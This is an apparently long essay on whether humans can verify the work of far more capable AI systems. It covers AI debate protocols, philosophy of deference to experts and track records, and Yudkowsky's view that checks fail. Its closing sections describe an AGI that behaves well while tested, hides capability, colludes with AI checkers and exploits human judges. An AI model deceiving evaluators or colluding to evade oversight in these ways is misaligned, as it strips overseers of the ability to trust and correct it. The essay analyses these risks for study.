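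Barnes and Christiano give a similar example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest. They don't think the example would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and stop treating a failure to find one as evidence. In the physics debates, however, they saw no such warning sign, because the honest arguments were also long and a mistake at any of many points would have ruined them too.

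In a debate, a liar can build an obfuscated argument by picking a claim that would support the wrong answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true. The liar then argues for it using more claims of the same kind, and repeats this many times. Some of the claims will be false, but even the liar doesn't know which ones, and so can't reveal them.

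Now suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and one is false but neither debater can locate it. A judge who checked ten steps at random would have about a 1 percent chance of finding the false one. The other 99 percent of the time, the judge would see ten correct steps, exactly as in an honest argument. To have a 50 percent chance of finding the mistake, the judge would have to check 512 steps.

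If the conclusion would still hold with up to 99 false steps, a liar would need at least 100, and ten random checks would find at least one false step about 64 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or would hold despite a few mistakes. They doubted that many important decisions are supported by such arguments. An experienced engineer may be justifiably 90 percent sure that a bridge is unsafe but unable to write out reasons that a layperson could check one at a time.

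### Estimating the mistakes

One response is to make Alice write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed in 2023 that an honest debater could then win with a reasonable amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version that people can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the version that another AI can judge is short.

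*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true, rather than having to say which are false. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way until they reach a claim a person can judge.

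In a simplified version of the 1,024-step argument, Bob knows that one step is false but not which one, so he gives every step a 99.9 percent chance of being true. To beat him, Alice has to find an estimate that is clearly wrong, and she can't, because she doesn't know where the mistake is either. She therefore loses, whereas under the old rules Bob lost if neither debater could find the flaw in her argument.

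This can keep an honest prover from winning. Suppose all 1,024 steps are true, but Bob gives each a 99.9 percent chance of being true. Together, these small doubts make Alice's conclusion look unlikely to him. She can prove any step she likes, but that corrects his estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for her to win.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to find a stable argument, in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the whole, and to be able to work out whether each part is true. If she can do both, she can always win. If her conclusion is false, an honest Bob with computing power comparable to hers can win on average, whether or not her argument is stable. Some true conclusions have no stable argument, and Alice will lose when she defends them.

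These guarantees also assume that training produces debaters who play well. The standard of truth is human judgment of the final small claims, so a mistake that every judge shares would go uncorrected. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem failed. Three other researchers found the error, corrected it and became coauthors, which is the kind of friendly-hostile cooperation that Popper had in mind.

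### How much the judge has to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers, improves the procedure. Bob now wins outright if he shows that Alice's argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims at random, weighted toward those that matter most, and the debate continues with that claim.

Suppose people agree to accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says two-thirds of the papers meet that standard. If the true figure is no more than half, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. A sixth is a quarter of two-thirds, so if Bob checks a random paper from those she counts, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 meet the standard, one bad paper could overturn the result, and Bob might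 have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, she loses for relying on such a narrow majority.

Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number ρ. If Alice's claim is false, a well-chosen random check has at least a 1 in ρ chance of examining a false part. For her two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. For an argument of 1,024 steps that must all be true, ρ is 1,024, the worst possible value for an argument of that length.

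If the debate goes down *d* levels before it reaches a claim that a person can judge, Bob's chance of exposing a lie is at least 1 in ρ*ᵈ*. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024. Judges would need about 3,000 such debates, settling one small claim in each, to have a 95 percent chance of catching Alice. If she divides every claim into 99 parts, there are 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, so this is far less work than checking them all. Li and colleagues also proved that no procedure can do substantially better if asking people is the only way to learn what they would judge.

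In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) reached a much more optimistic figure. They defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. For every problem that an efficient debate can settle, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They put it at around 20 bits for a question a million bits long.

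To see how little a judge needs to read, suppose that Alice's argument is a circuit of 1,024 logic gates, such as NANDs. She writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that she got wrong. The judge reads 13 bits: ten to identify the gate, two for its inputs and one for the output Alice gave. Alice loses if, for example, she wrote 1 for a NAND whose inputs are both 1.

This result assumes that Bob can always find the bad gate, whereas Li and colleagues assume only that he understands how Alice's argument fits together. If he can't find her mistake, a judge who reads 13 bits learns nothing useful, and catching her will take many more human judgments. The bits are also simpler than the questions a judge of policy would face. Anyone can check a NAND gate, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a paper supports a statistical assumption.

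### Christiano against Wentworth

Christiano helped propose AI debate and find its most serious flaw, and he still thinks evaluating work is generally easier than generating it. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disagrees. He thinks people get the idea from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition, and wrongly extend it to everything else.

Wentworth's counterexample is a computer program that eventually halts. Such a program is easy to write, since one that prints "hello" and stops will do. But Turing proved that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. If someone handed you a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops if it finds one, you would have no idea how to check whether it halts.

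Christiano replies that if you can't judge what you're given, you can ask for another. To find a program that halts, you don't need to be able to judge every program, only to recognize some that halt. If you ask for a tall pile of sand and can't decide whether six inches is tall, you can ask for a taller pile. This seems right as far as it goes, and Li and colleagues in effect make it a rule of debate, because Alice, one of the debaters, loses if her argument is too fragile to check.

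Being able to inspect a product helps a buyer less if they don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app. The buyer can see whether the app runs, but not whether the code has a security hole. A computer-checked proof could rule out some holes, but somebody would first have to specify exactly what the code should and shouldn't do, which can be as much work as writing it. A reviewer also has to deal with whatever techniques the program's author used, while the author can stick to ones they understand. Wentworth grants that AI systems will have some desirable properties that are easy to verify, but he doesn't think these will include everything that matters, or even everything people need to survive.

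Christiano accepts that checking is sometimes no easier than doing the work, so the disagreement is mainly over how often this happens and whether it happens where the stakes are highest. The answer also depends partly on whether people can safely reject work they can't check. A company can wait a month for cleaner code, but a government with a failing bank may have only a weekend to decide on an AGI's rescue plan. A country that rejects every plan it can't check may also fall behind one that doesn't.

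A capable opponent would improve the buyer's chances. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper on prover–estimator debate describes one AI system that writes code and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that a function gives the wrong result. The coding system cites the documentation of a library the function uses, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version of the library. The human judge then only has to check the version number. But if the reviewer missed the problem, or had a reason not to mention it, the buyer would still be in the position Wentworth describes. That buyer might learn more by asking how the contractor's earlier apps have held up.

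## The view that people should judge a reasoner's record, not its reasons

Someone buying an app can judge the contractor by how well their earlier apps have held up, without judging the code itself. People judge doctors, mechanics and accountants the same way, and they could do so with an AGI whose arguments they can't follow. Philosophers disagree about whether a good track record gives people good grounds for trust.

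### The expert disposes

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed some of the many things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding. He thought that such beliefs can be rational. A layperson may have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons, without knowing what the expert's reasons are. Hardwig had struggled with freshman calculus and suspected that he could never follow the evidence for relativity, however long he studied. (Deutsch would presumably have blamed his software.)

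Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, and one group spent about 60 more analyzing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

Hardwig concluded that laypeople should let experts judge their objections, a view Popper would have disliked. A layperson's objection may be devastating, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is. The layperson may therefore have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still seems good. If the expert were an AGI, people could still offer criticism, but the AGI would decide what it was worth.

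Hardwig accepted that laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thought accusations of this kind matter more when they come from laypeople, because other experts can test the arguments themselves and will catch a dishonest colleague. But he doubted that laypeople could expose any frauds except the more obvious ones. Asking other experts helps, but it only extends laypeople's reliance on experts. In a later paper, he called this kind of trust blind.

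### What a novice can find out

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that trust in experts doesn't have to be blind. He asked how a novice can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another, which philosophers now call the novice/expert problem. He compared the novice to a juror who must decide which of two eyewitnesses to believe. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

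Suppose two economists disagree on television about whether a cut in interest rates will cause inflation. If you can tell that one economist's premises are true and that they support her conclusion, you have what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. Novices can rarely do this, because many of the premises are esoteric, meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. But you might notice that she answers every point her opponent makes, while he never answers hers. Even if you can't tell whether her answers are correct, the best explanation may be that she knows more, which makes her more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification.

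He warned that a polished speaker can seem better informed than she is. This is a bigger problem with an AI system that could argue equally well for either answer, because its performance would be evidence of its skill but not of which answer is true.

Goldman's five sources of evidence are arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the expert (including credentials), the expert's interests and biases, and the expert's track record.

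Credentials are harder to interpret when the expert is an AI system. A medical school tests its students on a sample of what doctors do, and can expect those who pass to manage much of the rest. An AI system with the same marks might fail at something any doctor would find easy. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that users tend to infer broad competence from success at a narrow task. They think the step-by-step reasoning that many models display adds to the danger, because it resembles human thought but may not reflect how the model reached its answer. However, an examiner can give an AI system thousands of questions and repeat them in different words, which would be impractical with a medical student. Testing could therefore provide a lot of information about how well the system does the tasks covered.

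Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can use this comparison without knowing any oncology. An AI system earns no salary, but the company that sells it has revenue to protect, and anyone can find out which company that is. It is much harder to find out what the system's training has led it to favor. People know that money and prestige can bias other people, but they might not think to look for whatever biases an AGI.

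### Five copies of one expert

A novice who counts how many experts agree may get no more evidence than one of them would provide. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is right 80 percent of the time, so is every follower, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more by asking the followers.

He showed this with Bayes' rule, which says how far new evidence should change the odds on a claim. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* be the events that a first and a second expert endorse it. The novice should multiply the odds on *H* by two ratios:

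[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

The first ratio is the probability that the first expert endorses the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that the expert endorses it if it is false. If the question is yes-or-no and the expert is right 80 percent of the time whichever answer is correct, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. A novice who started at even odds should therefore move to 4 to 1 in favor of the claim when the expert endorses it.

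The second ratio is how much more likely the second expert is to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the second expert is equally good and makes independent mistakes, this ratio is also 4, and the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. If the second expert always agrees with the first, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Five independent experts who agree would give odds of 1,024 to 1, while five copies of one AI model that always answer alike would give only 4 to 1.

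A majority vote can therefore favor the less likely answer. If two independent experts say yes and the five copies say no, the copies win the vote five to two, even though the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of yes.

Real AI systems probably fall somewhere between copies and independent experts. A model may answer the same question differently on different tries, so an answer it gives five times is less likely to be a random slip. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so they may also share mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time, and the second repeats 90 percent of the first's correct answers and 60 percent of its mistakes. The second model is then only 1.5 times as likely to agree when the first is right as when it is wrong, so its agreement raises the odds that the answer is right from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1. Someone has to find the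 real figures by counting the mistakes that models share on questions with known answers.

Goldman adds that a second expert's agreement can count even if they didn't work out the answer independently. They need to have listened to the first expert's reasons and looked for objections the first expert hadn't considered, and they must be someone who would have disagreed if any had succeeded. This suggests that asking a second copy of a model to attack the first copy's answer is more useful than asking it the original question again, although it won't help with a mistake that neither copy can detect. This is part of the hope behind AI debate.

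### An eclipse in Santa Fe

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. But someone who can't judge answers in a field presumably can't tell how often an expert has been right. Goldman replies that a statement can be esoteric at one time and obvious at another. For example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see.

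An expert who repeatedly gets such things right probably knows something that novices don't. Luck is an especially poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses among thousands of medicines or an engineer plans a moon landing. People can then also trust other experts whom the proven ones have trained or vouched for.

Track records should be easier to get for AI systems than for people. Goldman concedes that a juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right, whereas an evaluator could put thousands of questions to an AI system within a week. But an AI system's record may soon be out of date, because a company may replace the model within months, whereas a surgeon's record over twenty years is all about the same person. The new model may have its predecessor's skills, but someone has to test it to find out.

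### Should the expert's opinion replace yours?

If an adviser's record is much better than yours, you could count her opinion as one more piece of evidence, or set your own reasons aside and believe what she believes. Philosophers call the second option preemption.

The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is roughly that a legitimate authority serves its subjects by helping them act on reasons they already have. They are likely to follow those reasons better by obeying the authority than by judging for themselves.

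Linda Zagzebski extends this from actions to beliefs. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says that someone's belief is authoritative for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to work it out myself. Their belief then replaces my other reasons instead of being added to them. She accepts that even a GPS system can be authoritative in this way, though she thinks authority between people also involves trust and is stronger for it.

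Raz's track-record argument for preemption uses the example of financial shares. Suppose an adviser is right about 90 shares in every 100, you are right about 70, and your mistakes have nothing to do with hers. You will disagree about 34 shares, and she will be right about 27 of them. You will be right about 90 shares if you always follow her, but only 80 if you overrule her on a random half of your disagreements.

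Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption, objected that this argument doesn't apply to beliefs. An investor must either sell or not sell, but a believer can also suspend judgment, which at least avoids being wrong. Zagzebski replied that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that you still do best by following the authority in those cases. This is a good reply if the authority admits when the evidence is inconclusive.

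The argument shows that you should usually side with the adviser, but not that you should forget your own opinion. When the two of you agree, she is right 63 times out of 66 (about 95 percent). When you disagree, she is right 27 times out of 34 (about 79 percent). Someone who had discarded their own opinion would put her chance of being right at 90 percent in both cases, and might skip a second opinion that was worth getting. You might also know something she doesn't, such as that a company's main factory has been idle for a month. If you can recognize some of the seven cases in which you are right and she is wrong, you can do better than she does.

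### Lange's exceptions

Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some AI systems may qualify as authorities because they are more reliable than human experts in narrow fields. But he argues that three familiar objections to preemption, which means letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons, apply even more strongly to AI.

One objection is that an authority may not have considered everything the layperson knows. A patient might assume that a diagnostic system with an excellent record has taken account of her recent trip to the tropics when nobody has given it that information, and the assumption becomes more natural as the system's record improves.

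Lange also worries that people who defer completely can become trapped in a community with bad authorities, because they have set aside the beliefs that might have warned them. AI systems can make this worse by selecting what people read. He says they also lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal that a human expert is unreliable. That is less true of current chatbots, which often express doubt and display what looks like reasoning. But if Lack and colleagues are right, the displayed reasoning may encourage people to defer without helping them notice mistakes.

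His remaining objection is that an AI system may take away a person's reasons without replacing them. Suppose a doctor replaces her own reading of a scan with a system's diagnosis, and the system doesn't show which features it relied on. She may have the right diagnosis, but she can't explain it, or correct it if the patient's condition changes.

Lange proposes that people treat an AI system's output as one reason among others. In practice, he would have them defer to a reliable system unless one of four things is true:

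- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemption than it sounds, since a user who finds no exception defers to the system. But the exceptions are well chosen, because they cover cases where a less reliable person might be right and the system wrong. Lange thinks that few current systems meet his standard for authority, but that narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close.

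The rule depends on people who can recognize the exceptions. Lange fears that doctors, lawyers and engineers who always defer will gradually lose their expertise, and he argues that his rule would protect it by keeping them alert. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and the rule may not give these professionals much practice. A radiologist who finds an exception in one scan out of 200 agrees with the system on the other 199. She would probably stay sharper if she had to record her own reading before seeing the system's, which would also give the patient a more independent second opinion. The hospital might stop paying for this separate reading once the system was much better than she was. Her students might then never learn to read a scan, and novices would lose the human experts they rely on to appraise the system.

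### Does it take an expert to spot one?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), Neil Levy agrees that Goldman's five sources are good signs of expertise, but denies that novices can use them to settle the disputes in which they most need help.

A novice can easily learn, for example, that climate scientists agree about climate change, but skeptics answer that the agreement is groupthink. To assess that charge, the novice would have to know how much climate scientists should rely on one another, since all scientists rely on colleagues to some extent and the right amount differs from field to field. Skeptics can also find scientists with excellent credentials, and point out that climate researchers depend on grants. Levy doesn't think these charges are sound, but he thinks it takes expertise to see why.

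Track records have similar problems. If your new brake pads work well, your mechanic is probably good at fitting them, but you still don't know whether you needed them. To find out, you might have to assign many drivers to mechanics at random. During the COVID-19 pandemic, experts disagreed about whether lockdowns did more harm than good. The answer depends partly on how economic slowdowns affect death rates, which experts have not settled even for the 2008 recession.

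Levy concludes that people use Goldman's criteria to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor's credentials, while someone who distrusts them may check credentials just as carefully but will prefer those from institutions they do trust. He compares novices who try to settle such disputes to experts who make claims about fields outside their own, a practice philosophers call epistemic trespassing.

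The best reply to Levy starts from his concession that some records are easy to assess. He says that disputes in those areas don't last, because people have already used the record to settle them. If so, his examples are the disputes that remain after people have settled the others this way. Climate skeptics and climate scientists presumably accept the same eclipse tables without needing to trust the same universities. Astronomers' record of predicting eclipses gives people a reason to trust them that doesn't depend on whom they trusted before.

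People could also create such records by requiring an AGI to make dated, numerical predictions and having someone publish the results. Levy wants institutions to make reliable sources easier to recognize, much as societies developed trade associations and stock exchanges when buyers and sellers could no longer rely on personal reputations. Novices would still have to trust whoever kept the records, but checking that a forecast was recorded correctly takes much less expertise than checking the reasoning behind it.

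This reply doesn't help much with lockdowns, because nobody can observe how the same country would have fared without one. An AGI's banking law would be hard to judge for the same reason. If no bank failed in the next ten years, the law might have prevented a crisis, or there might have been no crisis to prevent.

### A thousand correct answers

Suppose an AI system has made 1,000 predictions about whether unemployment would rise in a given region the following month, and all of them were correct. If those predictions were a fair sample, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that the system's error rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.3 percent. That figure is no guide to how well the system would answer a different kind of question, such as whether to abolish the central bank. Popper's point about theories also applies to advisers, who can succeed any number of times and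 still fail at something nobody has tested.

People reasonably trust a reasoner with a good record somewhat beyond the tasks that record covers. A doctor who is good at diagnosing flu is probably good at diagnosing bronchitis, because we have long experience of which human skills go together, but we have much less experience of this with AI. Lange would withhold deference outside the system's validated field, but it may take an expert to say where that field ends. Some of the questions people would most like to ask an AGI, such as how to govern a new technology, have few precedents to score. Outcomes may also come too late for people to check a prediction. Hardly anyone who read Goldman's article when it came out will live to see whether the eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130 occurs, and they can trust the prediction only because astronomers have predicted so many earlier eclipses.

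A record can also mislead if the agent has a reason to behave well temporarily. A treasurer who plans to steal a charity's endowment will first account for every penny of the petty cash. If she and an honest treasurer are equally likely to produce a thousand perfect petty cash reports, the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, as it was for the guru's followers. A trustee who put the odds that she was honest at 9 to 1 before reading the reports should still put them at 9 to 1 afterward. The reports are good evidence that she can keep accurate accounts, but they may also lead the trustees to give her control of the endowment.

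The philosophical literature on preemption discusses predatory experts, who exploit the people who trust them. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a restricted form of preemption, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. One case seems clear. If a doctor who has always given sensible advice suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day, any patient can see that something is wrong. But a competent doctor who wanted to harm the patient would prescribe a normal dose of the wrong pill, which the patient probably wouldn't notice.

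The trustees would learn more if the treasurer couldn't tell which accounts the auditors would check, or if the sums in her care grew so gradually that she never had an obvious moment to steal. Evaluators could likewise disguise an AGI's tests as real work and expand its powers in small steps, but the disguise would have to fool an agent that reasons better than they do.

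## The view that a large enough gap leaves no real check

If an agent could tell when it was being tested, its track record would be almost useless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a sufficiently capable AGI would also defeat people's other checks, at least where the stakes were highest. He writes, "There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable."

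Yudkowsky uses "pivotal output" to mean a plan or design powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is a plan to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it shows roughly how powerful the output would need to be. People might be able to check a weaker output, but he thinks a weaker one wouldn't protect them from the next company's AGI.

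He thinks people would work out which ideas were sound if they had a hundred years and could start again after every failure, so he doesn't claim that the problem is impossible in principle. But nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, so people would have to succeed the first time they ran an AGI capable of causing one.

### Plans with effects nobody can foresee

Some of Yudkowsky's argument applies even to an honest AGI. People ask for its help because they can't find a plan themselves. A plan that works must therefore use something they don't know, even if only that its steps lead to the result. So they can't work out everything the plan will do from what they already know.

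*Strong uncontainability*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates this with an air conditioner. Someone in the tenth century who wanted a cooler house might think of diverting a stream through the living room. If you showed them the blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because it relies on physical laws they have never heard of.

But this person lacks facts rather than the ability to understand them. You could teach them how pressure affects temperature, or switch on the air conditioner and let them feel the cold air. The essay leaves open whether an AGI would have methods it couldn't explain to people even after they had seen them work, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

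Yudkowsky's inference also fails for problems like Frank Cole's, where anyone can check the answer by multiplying. It works better for plans that affect the whole world, because their effects are hard to trace and a small trial may reveal little. You can test an air conditioner in one room, but burning the GPUs in one building wouldn't tell you much about what would happen if you burned all of them.

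Christiano answers that people who can't check a plan can ask for another. Yudkowsky replies that no plan is both checkable and powerful enough. His main evidence is that people have looked for such a plan and haven't found one. This is some reason to doubt that one exists, but it doesn't show that an AGI couldn't find one.

### An agent that wants to pass

On this view, an AGI with a reason to mislead people could also choose what to show them and hide how capable it was. Training might make this worse. If developers reward a system whenever people approve of its answers, it can earn the reward by fooling people as well as by helping them. If developers train the system until a detector stops flagging suspicious thoughts, they partly select for thoughts that the detector misses.

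Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AGIs to cooperate with each other, which would undermine AI debate because it relies on one AGI to expose another. Suppose one AGI secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the AGI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approved the design. If the checker could confirm this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, the two AGIs would never need to exchange a message. People couldn't join the bargain because they can't reason reliably about such code.

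This is quite speculative, because it requires AGIs that can predict each other very well and that both want something people would refuse them. A single checker that really wanted to expose bad designs would be enough to prevent the arrangement. Yudkowsky argues separately that nobody knows how to build such a checker, because training shapes what a system does without determining what it wants.

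### The judge as a target

An AGI might also succeed by exploiting the people who judge it. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes. If they tend to prefer confident answers, for example, a system that learns from their ratings will learn to sound confident. A much more capable system might find weaknesses that nobody has discovered. Yudkowsky concludes that human operators "are not secure systems," and mentions optical illusions, hypnosis and mania as signs of how strangely minds can behave.

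This differs from hiding a flaw in a plan because everything the AGI told its judges might be true. Better explanations wouldn't necessarily help either. Yudkowsky thinks people who saw the AGI's strategy for influencing them might still not understand why it worked.

Illusions show that human judgment has flaws, but they don't show that a speaker can make people believe anything. Two equal lines may look unequal, but anyone with a ruler can find out that they are equal. The AGI has much less to exploit in a check that relies on a ruler or a calculator than in one that relies on a judge's impression.

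The AGI must also have no other way to influence the result. According to *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. The entry adds that this holds only if the player can't turn some of its transistors into a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent in the face.

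### What ants could ask of people

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what people could usefully tell a superintelligent AI to do, even if it were willing to obey. He expects it to have options that no human could have imagined and that fit human concepts badly. People might then be unable to state the right instruction or the right objection.

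Conitzer can't give an example of an option no human has thought of, because he would have thought of it himself. He therefore imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They have never studied disease, so they do nothing useful when the ants start dying. In the second, the humans have more freedom and greatly enjoy killing anteaters, so they farm them. They drop each anteater beside a colony to spear it, and sometimes it eats a lot of ants first. The ants couldn't have forbidden this because they have no concept of an anteater farm, and nobody can explain it to them afterward.

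The ants could try to prevent such surprises by letting the humans do only things that ants recognize. The humans could then lead an infected ant away from the colony but couldn't develop a drug against the fungus, so many colonies would collapse. If the humans could only give advice, they could tell the ants where to find food but couldn't explain infection.

The ants could instead have the humans do whatever ants would want if they understood everything. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after some controversy, that the ants would probably like some ants to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature.

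Conitzer accepts that ants could never arrange this, and that people build AI systems whereas ants did not build people. These differences don't matter much, because he is asking what success would look like rather than how to achieve it. The size of the gap matters more. He describes a case in which an AI understands every subject about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could still contribute usefully in that case. He doubts that the gap will stay so small, because that would mean human brains can learn everything important, as Deutsch believes. He assumes that nobody alters those brains.

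The analogy is more convincing about plans than about results. Ants that could count might notice that anteaters had eaten more of them since the humans took over, and could complain about that without knowing what a farm was. Popper's voters criticize a government in much the same way. But the ants that died of the fungus could not have complained about the lack of a drug, because they didn't know one was possible. People could be in the same position if an AGI failed to offer them something they had never imagined.

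### Truths closed to human minds

Philosophers were debating the limits of human concepts long before supervising AGI became a common concern. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey's mind, for example, is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real.

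McGinn thinks that human minds can't grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. When people look inward, they find experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. When they examine the brain, they find things arranged in space, and no arrangement seems to explain why anyone feels anything. McGinn argues that scientists can't infer the missing property the way they inferred unseen molecules, because explaining physical observations will only ever require more physical properties.

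McGinn adds that a mind unable to grasp the solution to a problem may still recognize the problem. People might therefore be able to ask an AGI how brains produce consciousness but be unable to judge its answer. But McGinn's argument doesn't show that the AGI would know the answer. He writes that larger frontal lobes would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's work, the philosopher Jerry Fodor suggested that we may be "smart in the wrong way." An AGI that was smart in the same way would be no more able to solve the problem than we are, however much more capable it was in other respects.

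Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reply that McGinn conflates being unable to develop a correct theory with being unable to find one intuitive. Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, but mathematicians can calculate that it has 32 edges. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, although many of them find it baffling. A critic who only needs to test a theory's predictions may not need to find it intuitive.

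Boudry and colleagues also object to asking what a single unaided brain can grasp. People have instruments that detect ultraviolet light and computers that model the climate. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the Higgs boson's discovery, but the scientific community does. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time, because humans had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

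Like Deutsch, they therefore think anyone who declares a question closed must prove that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would help. They accept that inquiry might stop someday, but they expect it to slow gradually rather than end abruptly.

This is a good reply to McGinn, but it is less reassuring for people with a deadline, because the aliens' mistake took about 40,000 years to become obvious. The sciences that Boudry and colleagues discuss also study things that don't try to mislead anyone, whereas an AGI might choose an argument because people have trouble with it.

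Both sides appeal to quantum mechanics. Conitzer thinks it may lie near the limits of human comprehension, since physicists have made little progress in a century toward an intuitive understanding of it. Boudry and colleagues answer that experienced physicists do develop intuitions, and can often sense that a conclusion is wrong even when they can't say why. That ability is very useful to a critic, but it takes years of practice on problems whose answers someone has already confirmed.

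### All checks, or the ones that matter most

These arguments can support a strong thesis, that no check works once the gap is large enough, or a weak thesis, that checks fail exactly where the agent has the most to gain from people's errors.

The strong thesis is false if it covers every subject. *Strong uncontainability* itself makes an exception for tic-tac-toe, and adds that we know enough chemistry to be confident that no agent, however clever, can turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. An AGI also could not change the result of Cole's multiplication.

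The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers mathematical support for something close to the strong thesis. In *Unpredictability of AI*, he cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any method for deciding, for every possible program, whether it will show a given nontrivial behavior, such as producing a particular output. But as Christiano said of the halting problem, people can insist on programs they know how to check. The theorem also applies to unintelligent programs, so it doesn't show that checking gets harder as the capability gap grows.

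The weak thesis is much more plausible, and it would still be worrying. Suppose an AGI makes 10,000 claims, of which people can check 99 percent, and 100 of the claims are false. If the false claims are scattered at random, people will miss about one of them. If the AGI can identify which claims people can check and puts all its falsehoods among the 100 they can't, they will miss every one. They will also have found 9,900 correct claims and no mistakes, which may lead them to trust it more.

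Yudkowsky's argument about deception supports this weak thesis, because a deceptive agent can choose where to be honest. His argument about unforeseeable effects supports a slightly different claim, that checks will fail on large, novel plans whether or not the AGI gains from the failure. But those are also the plans on which a dishonest AGI would have most to gain. Similarly, the humans in Conitzer's anteater farm example exploit the limits of what the ants can conceive, without lying to them.

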